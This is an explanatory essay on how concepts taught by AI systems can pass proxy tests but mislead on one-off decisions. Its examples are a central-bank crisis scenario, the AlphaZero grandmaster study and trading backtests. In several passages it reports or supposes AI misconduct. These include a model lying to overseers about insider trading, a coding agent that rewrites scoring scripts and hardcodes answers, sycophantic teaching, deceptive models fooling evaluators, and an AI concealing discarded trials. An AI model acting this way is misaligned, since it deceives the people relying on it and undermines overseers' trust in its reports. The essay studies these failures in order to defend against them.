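# AI-Taught Concepts That Pass Their Tests but Mislead on the Real Decision

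## What it takes to test a concept taught by an AI

A taught concept is a new category, quantity or rule that people learn from an AI system, usually with an explanation, and then use in their own judgments. People may come to need such concepts because an AI system can find plans that work for reasons nobody has words for. Someone who has to approve such a plan can either trust it or learn enough of the system's vocabulary to judge it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) argues for learning the vocabulary. The paper uses the term "machine concept" for a property whose value for any input depends on some function of the machine. Machine concepts range from the familiar, such as whether a chatbot would refuse a given request, to the unfamiliar, such as the firing of one numbered neuron.

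People can benefit from lessons of this kind. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, who found that human Go players had improved thanks to the unconventional moves of superhuman programs. But a Go player can test a strange idea by trying it in a hundred games and counting the wins, whereas many of the decisions for which people would most want a smarter adviser come up only once.

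### A number for one use

In an invented example, a cyberattack has frozen payments at several lenders, and the central bank has until Friday to decide how to respond. It has never faced this kind of emergency. An AI system advises it to lend heavily to a dozen obscure clearing firms and give no help to two large banks. This looks perverse by the measures the staff know, such as capital and leverage. So the AI teaches them a new quantity called hidden fragility, which is meant to measure how much damage an institution's failure would pass on to the others. The staff work through examples until they can estimate it themselves, and they find that it was high at the right institutions before every crisis on record. Judged by hidden fragility, the AI's plan makes good sense.

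Friday's decision is the target case, meaning the consequential decision that people want the concept for and whose outcome they cannot check beforehand. The bank may not learn much afterwards either. Fell, Gardó and colleagues (2026) note in *From dictionaries to AI*, a European Central Bank (ECB) feature, that a warning can look wrong in hindsight because somebody acted on it in time. If the bank lends and nothing collapses, the loans may have prevented a collapse, or the clearing firms may never have been in danger.

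Past crises are a poor test of whether a concept will hold in the next one. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, argue that every financial crisis differs from earlier ones in important ways, partly because supervisors guard against repeats and trouble starts where they are not looking. They add that the data that would reveal the trouble arrive too late, and that nobody can predict how the politicians and bank chiefs of the day will react. They conclude that AI is least reliable when the most important decisions have to be made. Crises are also too rare to provide much data. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, puts their frequency at one in 43 years. Even past crises are hard to explain. Rose and Spiegel (2009), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, tested more than sixty possible causes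 and could not link most of the commonly cited ones to which countries the crisis hit. This left them sceptical of early-warning systems, which must also predict when a crisis will happen.

Central banks have tools a little like hidden fragility. One is SPOT, an ECB indicator that uses language models to read financial news from 2005 to 2026 and rate possible trigger events for probability, severity, timing and source. According to Cyprus Mail's *AI could strengthen financial stability monitoring* (2026), SPOT rose before the global financial crisis, the euro area debt crisis, the Covid-19 pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and adding it to a standard model improved estimates of the downside risks to growth. That record is good, but a language model rating an article from 2007 has usually been trained on plenty of text about 2008, so hindsight may affect its ratings. Fell and colleagues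 say AI text-reading tools complement expert judgement and stress tests but do not replace them. The trade site Finadium describes another method, a combination of 26 models that predicted systemic crises in four European countries three years ahead when tested on data not used to fit it. This method cannot predict a type of crisis that has never happened, and Finadium's summary gives a cyberattack as an example.

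AI safety researchers have the same trouble with one of their target cases. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can safely put an advanced AI where it could do serious harm and watch whether it does. Physicists abandoned the luminiferous aether because experiments could eventually contradict it, but a wrong verdict that an AI is safe could lead people to deploy it before anyone finds the mistake.

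### The substitutes

In a proxy test, people check cases they can score instead of the target case. The central bank can choose from six kinds of proxy test.

- A backtest runs the rule on past data. Did hidden fragility rise before earlier crises, and at the right institutions?
- For a simulation, the staff build an artificial financial system, hit it with a shock, and see whether the firms with high scores do the most damage.
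- A consistency check needs no outcomes at all. The staff ask for the same quantity in two ways and compare the answers; a firm's score should not jump because someone has reordered the spreadsheet.
- Human understanding or approval: the staff predict the score of firms they have not studied, or a panel of economists reads the explanation and endorses it.
- Attempted refutation means setting a person or a rival AI to find a firm for which the measure gives an absurd result.
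- Comparison with the model's internals looks at the activity inside the network while it computes hidden fragility, to see whether that activity matches the explanation the staff received. Its appeal rests partly on an argument that tests from the outside cannot single out an honest reporter.

The fourth kind, human understanding, is easy to overrate. Kim and colleagues propose measuring it by how well a person predicts the machine's concept on new examples or, where nobody can query the concept directly, by how well the person then does at some task. They accept that both measures are proxies, since nobody can inspect a mental model directly. Prediction measures how well the concept was taught, so an economist could guess every hidden fragility score correctly even if the concept were worthless.

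### Three routes to a gamed concept

A gamed concept is one that passes its proxy tests for reasons that do not carry over to the target case, whether or not anyone intended this. A concept can become gamed in three ways.

The AI teaching the concept may intend to mislead, perhaps because the loans to the clearing firms would serve some aim of its own. It could construct a measure that fits all the historical data and goes wrong only on Friday, and it could easily tell an unprecedented emergency from a test. Danielsson and Uthemann cite an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which a language model, told to obey securities law and maximise profit, traded on inside information and then lied about it to its overseers. Inventing a false economic quantity goes much further than lying about a trade, but the experiment shows that we can't simply assume an AI has no intention to deceive. Kim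 and colleagues concede that learning by conversation depends on a cooperative model and may be the wrong method for a deceptive one.

Or the teacher may be sycophantic, inclined to tell its users what they will approve of instead of what is accurate. If the governor has complained about clearing firms for years, the governor will welcome a measure that blames them. Sycophancy need not be deliberate, since training on human approval can produce it. Bowkis and colleagues observe that such training makes research look correct to human judges, so the remaining errors resemble the ones that humans miss. A panel's approval is then weak evidence that the concept is accurate.

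The last route, selection pressure, needs no intent or flattery. Keeping whichever of many candidates scores best favours flaws that the score doesn't measure. The AI might generate a thousand formulas, score them all against past crises and teach the winner in good faith. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law, and two of them fit the bank closely. In the regressional kind, the score correlates imperfectly with the goal, so the top scorer will predictably do worse on the goal than its score suggests. In the extremal kind, hard optimisation pushes a choice out of the range where the correlation held. An unprecedented crisis can also take a measure outside that range, even if nobody optimised hard.

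A good deal of evidence supports this route. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent the papers, code and data for 12 scientific prediction tasks and asked it to improve on the published scores. It gamed the evaluation on 5 of the 12, for instance by reporting only a favourable part of the test set, changing the scoring script or writing the answers directly into the program. They stress that this "need not require malicious intent", because scientific code often lacks fixed data splits or a clear metric, and an aggressive optimiser will exploit those gaps. In their main experiment they kept the test set and the scoring out of the agents' reach, and the auditors flagged no run. But the researchers had also repaired every task by hand first, so that result can't be attributed to the locked test set alone. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a subtler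 case, from an evaluation by Owen, in which agents ran many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. Little of the claimed improvement remained once that selection was removed.

The closest thing to hidden fragility in this literature comes from particle physics. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, asked coding agents to find a quantity that distinguishes two particles, muons and electrons, by the arrival times of their light at a simulated detector in ice. Three of the five agents that worked without hints computed the share of light arriving in the first 20 to 25 percent of each event's own time span. At 10 metres this share separated the particles well, averaging 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. It did so because electron events contain about eight times as many photons, so a few late arrivals stretch the time span and most of the light falls in its first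 quarter. The agents instead explained that electrons produce a sharper burst of early light. With a fixed window of one nanosecond, the order at 10 metres reverses, to 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. At 25 metres, where both particles leave about four photons per event, both averages for the original quantity were 0.51. Nobody intended to deceive, and the quantity would have kept passing fresh tests at 10 metres.

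### What a pass is worth

Whichever route produced it, a gamed concept looks the same to the central bank: a fine record and a plausible explanation. What the bank needs to know is how far a pass should move it. The likelihood ratio of a pass is how much more often a sound concept passes a test than a gamed one does:

likelihood ratio = (pass rate of sound concepts) ÷ (pass rate of gamed concepts)

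Passing the test multiplies the odds that a concept is sound by the pass rate for sound concepts divided by the pass rate for gamed ones. If the bank's staff are 80 percent confident beforehand that the concept "hidden fragility" is sound, their odds are 4 to 1. If sound and gamed concepts both pass 90 percent of the time, the ratio is 1 and the staff's confidence stays at 80 percent. If sound concepts pass 90 percent of the time but gamed ones pass only 10 percent, the ratio is 9, so the odds rise to 36 to 1 and their confidence to about 97 percent.

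| Gamed concepts pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 88% | 44% |
| 10% | 9 | 97% | 31% |
| 1% | 90 | 99.7% | 29% |

Sound concepts do equally well in every row, so how impressive a pass is here depends entirely on how bad concepts do. People who admire a backtest seldom ask about that. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes the top row's situation in AI safety, where high scores are consistent with both well-behaved and deceptive models once models can learn to deceive their evaluators.

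The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo argues in *Severe Testing* (2025) for a severity requirement, under which data count as evidence for a claim only so far as the claim has passed a test that would probably have exposed it if it were false. She criticizes the likelihood ratio, also called the Bayes factor, partly because a ratio computed from the data alone is the same whether someone stated the hypothesis in advance or searched for one that fits. For example, suppose any single unsound formula has a 10 percent chance of passing the backtest, and the AI tries twenty independent unsound formulas and teaches whichever passes. The chance that at least one passes is about 88 percent. The ratio that looked like 9 is then barely above 1, so the bank should still be about 80 percent confident. To correct for the search, the bank has to calculate the ratio's lower number for the whole procedure,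 which requires knowing how many formulas the AI discarded.

Mayo also complains that beating one rival hypothesis does not rule out the rest. A single white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black but barely supports the claim that 90 percent of them are white. Similarly, hidden fragility may easily beat a random number in a backtest but do no better than a formula that just tracks firm size. The calculation should include only gamed concepts that fit the past about as well as the truth would.

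The bank also can't simply add more tests. Two independent passes, each with a ratio of 9, would raise its odds from 4 to 1 to 324 to 1, but a second test that shares the first one's blind spot adds almost nothing. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each find a new AI safe but all rely on the same unproven theory of how such systems behave. Anyone who counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence will be badly overconfident. A backtest and a simulation that the staff tuned to the same past crises would have much the same problem.

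A better test applies the concept to cases that weren't used to justify it. Eulig checked the agents' general rules at distances the agents had not used to justify them, which exposed four of the seven faulty explanations in the study. The other three, which concerned early light, showed up only when compared with a quantity already known to be right, which nobody has for a truly new problem. Both checks came after the faults were known, so exposing all seven doesn't show how often the checks would catch unknown faults. Eulig also grants that a pass "narrows suspicion" without proving the explanation. Testing at too great a distance is also uninformative. At 25 metres, so little light arrives that even the correct quantity hardly separates the particles, and a test can't identify gamed concepts if sound ones fail it just as often.

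The central bank will have to estimate these pass rates. It can guess, or it can have someone build gamed measures on purpose and count how many pass. The main question about its tests, and about the test in every case that follows, is how often a gamed concept would have passed.

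## Chess concepts from AlphaZero taught to four grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the network of AlphaZero, a chess program from the AI company DeepMind, for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. Their paper, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; first version circulated in 2023), describes one of the best-documented attempts to teach experts a machine's concepts. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and was rewarded only for game results, so its training did not reward it for influencing what people believed about its ideas.

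### Finding a concept that has no name

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task and leaves out irrelevant details. They represent it as a vector, a list of numbers that gives a direction among the network's activations (the values the network computes internally for a given position). The method relies on the strong assumption that concepts correspond to directions. This assumption has held up in many other networks, but the method will miss any concept that AlphaZero stores in another way.

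AlphaZero picks a move by searching a tree of possible continuations. The researchers took the line of play that the search preferred and set it beside lines that the search had rejected. If some idea explains the preference, the matching direction should be more active along the preferred line. For each candidate concept they therefore solved this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

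Here v is the concept vector, z⁺ₜ is the activations t steps into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the activations at the same step of a rejected line. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, and minimising it drives most of them to zero. An all-zero vector would satisfy the inequality, so in practice the gap has to be positive. The problem is convex, so a computer can find the best solution without getting stuck at a local optimum. For concepts about preventing something, the inequality is reversed. The researchers also added rejected lines that branch off later in the sequence, so that fewer vectors would fit by accident.

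The researchers looked where new ideas seemed most likely to be found. They used positions from AlphaZero's games in which the program disagreed about the best move with a version of itself rated 75 points lower on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating system. A 75-point edge means taking about 61 percent of the points in a match, so the two versions were close in strength, and the differences between them had probably developed late in training. The researchers also concentrated on two layers of the network where AlphaZero's games produced more varied activations than grandmasters' games did. In one of these layers, the activations spanned 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters'.

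Many of the resulting vectors stood for familiar ideas or fitted only a single position, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. The researchers collected example positions in which the inequalities held all along AlphaZero's preferred line. As the student, they used an early snapshot of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move less than 20 percent of the time. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. Students learned more from a concept's examples than from random positions out of AlphaZero's games, and 50 passes through a small set of examples improved them as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play training would have.

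The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each remaining vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, then from those in human games. They kept the vector only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error no matter how many directions they used. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining vectors, so fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates passed both filters.

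In an example of one such concept, most players would press their attack by capturing with a rook near Black's king. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and regroups on the other side of the board. This slow plan gives Black time to respond, but AlphaZero finds no other plan that keeps the advantage. Schut and colleagues can describe the concept only roughly, as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

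### Four pupils

Since nobody could put the concepts into words, the researchers taught them with puzzles. The four grandmasters had all held world championship titles. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, though the published scores are anonymous. Each got a different set of three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles drawn from the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to.

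| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four grandmasters improved, and the overall success rate rose from 25 to 47 percent. But nearly half of the extra puzzles solved came from one player, who had started at zero and could not have got worse. The fourth player gained only one puzzle. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten concepts that changed would show a rise about one time in eighteen. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain very unlikely to be due to chance. That error looks too small, because with this many rises and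 falls, a standard error calculated across the 13 concepts can't be lower than about 0.32.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and list several things besides learning that could have raised the scores, such as easier puzzles in the final round. The most awkward is priming. After an afternoon of studying queen retreats and quiet pawn moves, a player may start looking for strange moves. They answer that players at this level always look for non-obvious ideas, so priming should affect them less. They may be right, but a control group of a few more grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves in randomly chosen positions would have settled the question. The student network experiment had this control, and its results give some support to the priming worry. Student networks trained on one concept's examples also got better at random positions, so part of what they learned wasn't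 specific to the concept.

In the Lichess post, the blogger raises a different doubt, about one of the published puzzles. The grandmaster moved a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then brings it back. The pawn advance weakens Black's king just enough that White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better. Without it, the same sacrifice loses. The blogger suspects that strong players often know the idea but miss the move because they overlook something deep in the variations. If so, AlphaZero was better at calculating, and there was no missing concept to teach. It would then be a little surprising that scores on new puzzles rose at all, unless the lesson led players to spend their calculating time on more unusual moves.

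### Agreeing with the teacher

A puzzle counted as solved when the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move. Similarly, a student network's score was the share of positions in which it chose the same move as its teacher. Both tests therefore measured agreement with the teacher, and a student who copied any bad habit of AlphaZero's would have been marked correct.

In chess, agreement with AlphaZero is evidence of being right because people can test the program's strength without relying on its own evaluations. The rules decide who wins, and a program that keeps beating strong opponents must be choosing good moves most of the time. A student whose moves become more like AlphaZero's is therefore probably playing better chess. This inference is reasonable, but all the evidence for it comes from games that were not part of the study.

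*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes superhuman play, which beats people or strong programs, from perfect play, which finds an optimal move in every legal position. It tests Connect Four and Chomp, where an exact solver can supply the right answers, and warns that an AlphaZero-style program can win very often and still miss some of them. Full-scale chess has no such solver. Because a win rate measures the whole player, one faulty idea among thousands of good ones would hardly lower it.

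Strength in standard chess may not carry over to a close variant, either. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examines a different chess network, built by Ruoss and colleagues. The network plays standard chess at a rating of 2750, about the level of the world's best humans. In Chess960, which keeps the rules but shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start, it falls towards amateur level. Someone who had learned from the network and trusted its record would have seen no sign of this weakness in its standard games.

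Kim and colleagues suggest measuring whether the player's Elo rating improves. This would be a better test because a rating depends on results against other players rather than agreement with AlphaZero. However, showing an effect would take many games, and the effect of one lesson on three or four rare ideas might be too small to detect.

### If AlphaZero had been crooked

Suppose someone had tampered with the network so that its search overrated one losing plan in one rare type of endgame, but it still played brilliantly everywhere else and its rating barely changed. Would the study have caught the false concept?

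If the program had been tampered with so that its search preferred a losing plan, the optimisation would not have filtered that plan out, because it looks for a direction that accounts for what the search prefers. Comparing the program with its weaker, untampered predecessor would, if anything, make the plan more likely to be selected, because the two versions would disagree about it. The later version is usually right when they disagree, but the comparison cannot identify the exceptions.

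Teachability helps filter out noise, because a vector that fits one position by luck should fail the test. The likelihood ratio of a pass, as used in the previous section, is therefore high when a true concept is compared with an accidental one. It is probably close to 1 when the comparison is with the planted concept, because a student can learn a consistent mistake as easily as a consistent insight. It might even fall below 1, since whoever designs a false concept can make it simple, while a true one may be as hard to grasp as the grandmasters found some of these puzzles.

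Human experts tend to avoid losing plans, so such plans are likely to be rare in their games and to pass the novelty filter as new. To find concepts that people don't know, the filter discards those they already have the experience to judge.

As well as submitting answers, the grandmasters read through AlphaZero's lines and commented on them, calling ideas "clever" and "very nice". A world champion shown a plan that plainly loses would very likely object, so this review is a safeguard against bad plans that a grandmaster could refute. But the grandmasters also called some of the positions very complicated, and the researchers were looking for ideas at the edge of what they could follow.

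In chess, someone can easily expose a flawed plan by playing out the endgame against an unrelated engine. The central bank has no equivalent test because it can't replay Friday with a different set of loans. If it copied the rest of the chess study, including the held-out examples, improving scores would show only that its staff now agree with the AI about hidden fragility.

### Counting points instead of matches

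A later experiment kept the two measures separate. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) paid 1,155 people to find routes through small networks in which every link carried a gain or a loss. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each, which people dislike doing. The researchers arranged the players into 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines that had trained on 1,000 networks. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five predecessors, picked one to learn from, and then played networks they had never seen.

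Of the 600 people in the all-human populations, one discovered the best strategy and four others learned it from that player. In all 15 mixed populations, people learned it from the machines, and in 9 of them it survived to the last generation. After the first generation, players in the mixed populations earned about 309 points more on average than those in the all-human populations. In the last generation, four steps removed from any machine, they still earned about 229 more. Brinkmann and colleagues also found that people more often made the move a machine would have made. Players earned points for how well they did the task, not for matching the machines, and the all-human populations provided a control group, which the chess study lacked. Between 30 and 50 percent of the players in the mixed populations could also state the strategy in writing.

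Ninety percent of the first learners chose to copy a machine, without knowing it was one, because its score was visibly higher. In the researchers' computer simulation of the process, the machines' advantage disappeared when learners chose their teachers at random. Good machine ideas spread because people could see them succeed, so none of this covers a target case, where nobody can see the payoff in advance.

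### A teacher that talks

AlphaZero could only show its moves, but language models can also give reasons. *AI Finds A Way* cites work by Ma and colleagues (2026) in which models justify their actions in English. Such explanations don't always teach people much, however. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tested whether explanations generated by language models could teach people a strategy for choosing which examples to ask about next, compared with concise explanations written by experts and with people learning on their own. The generated explanations were not yet good enough to teach the strategy, and quality scores produced with language models poorly measured what people had learned. A bank that asked one AI to grade another's lesson would be relying on much the same kind of score.

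Kim and colleagues think conversation can do better than a one-off explanation, which relies on a guess about what the learner is missing. Been Kim also worked on the AlphaZero study, and their proposal, called agentic interpretability, reads partly as a sequel to it. Over many turns, the model takes the initiative in explaining itself and keeps track of what the user knows, which helps the user form an accurate picture of the model. A conversational AlphaZero could notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, and build puzzles just beyond what that player can manage alone. It might also be trained to use a new word for the concept it is teaching. The player could ask why another move was worse, which the four grandmasters could not do.

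They also argue that people should start soon. In 2025, they judged that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, open deception, so people had a chance to catch up while the models teaching them were still cooperative. A deceptive model can steer a conversation away from the behaviour that matters, so they suggest that examining the network directly may be better for high-stakes uses.

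The features that make such a model a good teacher would also help it mislead. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a model's picture of its user can change its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways. A model could use that picture to tell users what they would like to hear, or to deceive them about things they can't check. Even an honest, cooperative model could teach a useful concept with a false explanation, because models often can't accurately explain their own behaviour. Eulig's coding agents did much the same with their burst of early light.

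For the deceptive case, Kim and colleagues imagine "open-model surgery", in which researchers would question the model while switching off connections inside it or amplifying its activations, and would ask it to explain what changed. A lying model would have to keep its answers consistent with evidence it didn't control. The proposal is still hypothetical, and it works best against a teacher that gives a false account of itself. The tampered AlphaZero could describe its losing plan accurately, and every intervention would confirm that it preferred that plan.

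## Trading rules that pass backtests

Unlike a chess plan, which can be tried again against another opponent, a trading rule can be tested on only one market history, and many people have already searched that history for rules that would have made money. The best rule from a large search will look good even if every rule tried was worthless. Finance researchers have therefore spent decades on this problem, which affects any taught concept chosen for its track record.

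### The best of a thousand worthless rules

The usual score for a trading rule is the Sharpe ratio. It takes the rule's average return above that of a safe asset, μ, and divides it by the standard deviation of those returns, σ. With q returns a year, the annual figure is:

Sharpe ratio = (μ ÷ σ) × √q

For comparison, Gencay (2026) calculates in *What survives honest evaluation?* that an S&P 500 index fund had a ratio of 0.98 from 2017 to 2021 and 0.67 from 2022 to 2025.

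A worthless rule has a true Sharpe ratio of zero. Measured over y years, though, its ratio will land somewhere around zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√y. Anyone who tries many such rules and keeps the best is picking the luckiest. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, whose team included Marcos López de Prado, give an approximation for how well the best of N independent worthless rules should do:

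expected best ≈ (1/√y) × [(1 − γ) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e))]

Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For 1,000 rules the two Z⁻¹ terms are 3.09 and 3.38, and their weighted average is 3.25. Dividing by √5 for five years of data gives 1.46. So the best of 1,000 useless rules should look about one and a half times as good as the index fund did in its better period.

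| Worthless rules tried | Expected best, 1 year of data | 5 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 3.25 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 2.18 | 1.09 |

The expected best Sharpe ratio rises quickly over the first few rules tried and slowly after that. With five years of data, 45 attempts are enough to bring it to 1, while going from a thousand rules to a million raises it by only 50%. The formula assumes that the rules are independent, so a thousand slight variations on one idea count as far fewer than a thousand rules.

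Bailey and colleagues demonstrated the effect on about four years of randomly generated daily prices. They searched 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule, varying the day to enter, how long to hold, when to cut losses and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A significance test that did not account for the search gave a less than 1 percent chance that the rule's true ratio was below zero, even though the prices contained no pattern to exploit.

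They suspect that most real backtests that beat the market combine some valid insight with some overfitting, meaning a fit to accidents of the past. That can still be expensive, because an investor who believes the inflated figure will bet too much on a rule that works only slightly. If performance tends to reverse over time, as it does in most hedge funds' records, the best past performer can be expected to do worse than the others.

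### Correcting for the search

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned this arithmetic into a test. The analyst first works out the score that the best of N worthless rules should reach, using the formula above but replacing 1/√y with the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all the rules tried. Call this threshold SR₀. The deflated Sharpe ratio, or DSR, is then roughly the confidence that the chosen rule's true ratio beats the threshold:

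DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − skewness × SR + ¼(kurtosis − 1) × SR²)]

SR is the chosen rule's Sharpe ratio per period, and SR₀ is in the same units. T is the number of returns, and Φ turns the result into a probability. The denominator adjusts for lopsided returns and extreme days, which make a Sharpe ratio less reliable. Gencay requires a DSR of at least 0.95.

The threshold can be very high. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) records 545 trials and tests its strategies over 139 days, which puts the threshold at 0.26 per day, or about 4 a year. None of its strategies came close. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) picked the best of 901 ways of trading one pair of stocks against each other and got a DSR of 0.423, so luck could explain the winner's performance.

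The analyst can calculate most of the inputs to the deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) from the chosen rule's returns. But those returns don't show how many rules were tried or how widely their scores varied, so whoever ran the search has to report both. Suppose an AI tries 1,000 worthless rules on five years of data and teaches the winner, which has a Sharpe ratio of 1.46. If the AI reports all 1,000 trials, the DSR is about 0.50. If it reports only one, SR₀ drops to zero and the DSR rises to 0.999.

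Bailey and colleagues compare hidden trials to an old fraud. A manager emails 1,024 people, telling half that the market will rise and half that it will fall. Each month the manager drops everyone who got the wrong forecast and splits the rest again. After ten months, one person has received ten correct forecasts in a row and could check every email against the market without finding an error.

Counting how many strategies were tried takes some care, even when done honestly. In *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of four prompts and three memory settings, with each combination run five times. A researcher who picks the combination with the best average has chosen among 12 candidates, but one who picks the best single run has chosen among 60. Similar prompts also produce similar trades, so the number of variants overstates the number of independent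 trials. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026) describes a search that makes its test stricter as it runs, but claims no guaranteed limit on false discoveries because the candidate strategies depend on one another.

A second statistic, the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO), asks whether choosing the past winner helps at all. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, calculate it as follows:

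1. Put the returns of all N rules side by side, with one column per rule and one row per day.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of blocks, such as 16.
3. Take half the blocks, find the rule with the best Sharpe ratio on them, and see where it ranks on the other half.
4. Repeat this for every way of choosing half the blocks. With 16 blocks there are 12,870 ways.
5. The PBO is the share of these splits in which the winner on one half falls below the median on the other.

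For the random prices above, the best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27 and the PBO was 55 percent. When Bailey and colleagues planted a real monthly effect in similar prices, the best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.54 and the PBO was 13 percent. An investor could hardly have known from the Sharpe ratios alone which rule to trust.

Calculating the PBO requires the full returns of every rule tried. A dishonest teacher can make it too low by leaving out failed rules, or by padding the table with hopeless ones so that even a mediocre winner stays above the median. Bailey and colleagues also warn against searching for a rule with a low PBO, because the search will overfit that number too, much as programs evolved against a faulty automatic checker end up satisfying the checker.

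One answer is to have software, not the AI teacher, keep the record of trials. Gencay's trading agent can build strategies only by calling a fixed set of tools, and the system logs every strategy it evaluates. *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes a research engine that links each record to the previous one by a cryptographic hash, so anyone can detect a deletion. Such logs make it hard to hide trials run inside the system, but they omit rules that other people tried and wrote about. A language model may have read about those rules before it proposed its first one.

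### Using up the held-out period

The simplest defence is to choose a rule without using the last few years of data, then test it on those years. This works only once, because if the rule fails and the researcher tries another, the held-out years begin to influence the choice, and the rule finally chosen is picked partly for its luck in those years. If a researcher tests twenty worthless rules on one held-out year and keeps the best, the formula gives an expected Sharpe ratio of 1.9 for that year. Xu and colleagues found a clear example in FinMem, a trading agent whose developers chose its attitude to risk by seeing which setting earned the most during the test.

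Held-out data can influence a trading rule even before the rule is tested on it. Bailey and colleagues point out that anyone experienced in finance already knows how markets behaved in the held-out years and may design a rule around that knowledge without meaning to. They praise Leinweber and Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and promised to publish its results on the next six months of prices, which nobody had yet seen.

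The software in Zhang's engine allows only one test on the last period. It writes a permanent record before opening the data, and even a crash uses up the attempt. In one campaign, a language model proposed selling a form of insurance against same-day falls in a fund of technology stocks, on Mondays and Tuesdays when the price was high enough. The rule had a Sharpe ratio of 2.94 on the period used to find it and 3.34 on a second, validation period. On the last period, from February to August 2026, the ratio was 0.26 and the profit per trade was about 90 percent lower. A researcher who had stopped after the second test would have adopted the rule. But the second test had only 43 trades and the third had 72, so some of the decline may be chance.

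### Look-ahead and the model's memory

These corrections all assume that the rule used only information available at the time. Look-ahead violates that assumption, and more held-out data won't reveal it. Gencay showed this by planting a rule that traded on the next day's return. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 on the design period and 51.5 on the held-out one, and its DSR was 1.00, the maximum, because the rule used future returns in both periods.

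A ratio of 35 is not believable, but ordinary look-ahead produces more plausible results. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested a rule that buys a stock for a day after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. With headlines matched to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 0.32 percent per trade. But 178 of the headlines had come out after the market closed, so the backtest was trading on them before they were published. With the actual publication times and trades at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.07 percent per trade.

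Language models add a source of look-ahead that no audit of the backtest data can find, because their training data may cover the test period. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day stretches of 2022, without giving it any data. Its answers had the right direction 75 percent of the time, against 53 percent for always choosing the more common direction, and had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. For dates after its training data end, the correlation fell to 0.25 and was no longer clearly different from zero.

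Memorized outcomes can also inflate the record of any AI forecaster scored on past events. A model that gives a high probability to an election result from its training data is recalling the result rather than predicting it, and SPOT may be doing the same when it rates old news.

People have tried several remedies, and each leaves something uncovered.

- **Masking.** Wang's blind runs replace company names with codes and dates with day numbers, and rescale every price to start at 100. This makes recall harder. Xu and colleagues caution that the remaining context can still give the episode away, and that masking also changes the task. Asking the model what it remembers has a similar weakness, since a model that fails to recall something under one prompt may do so under another.
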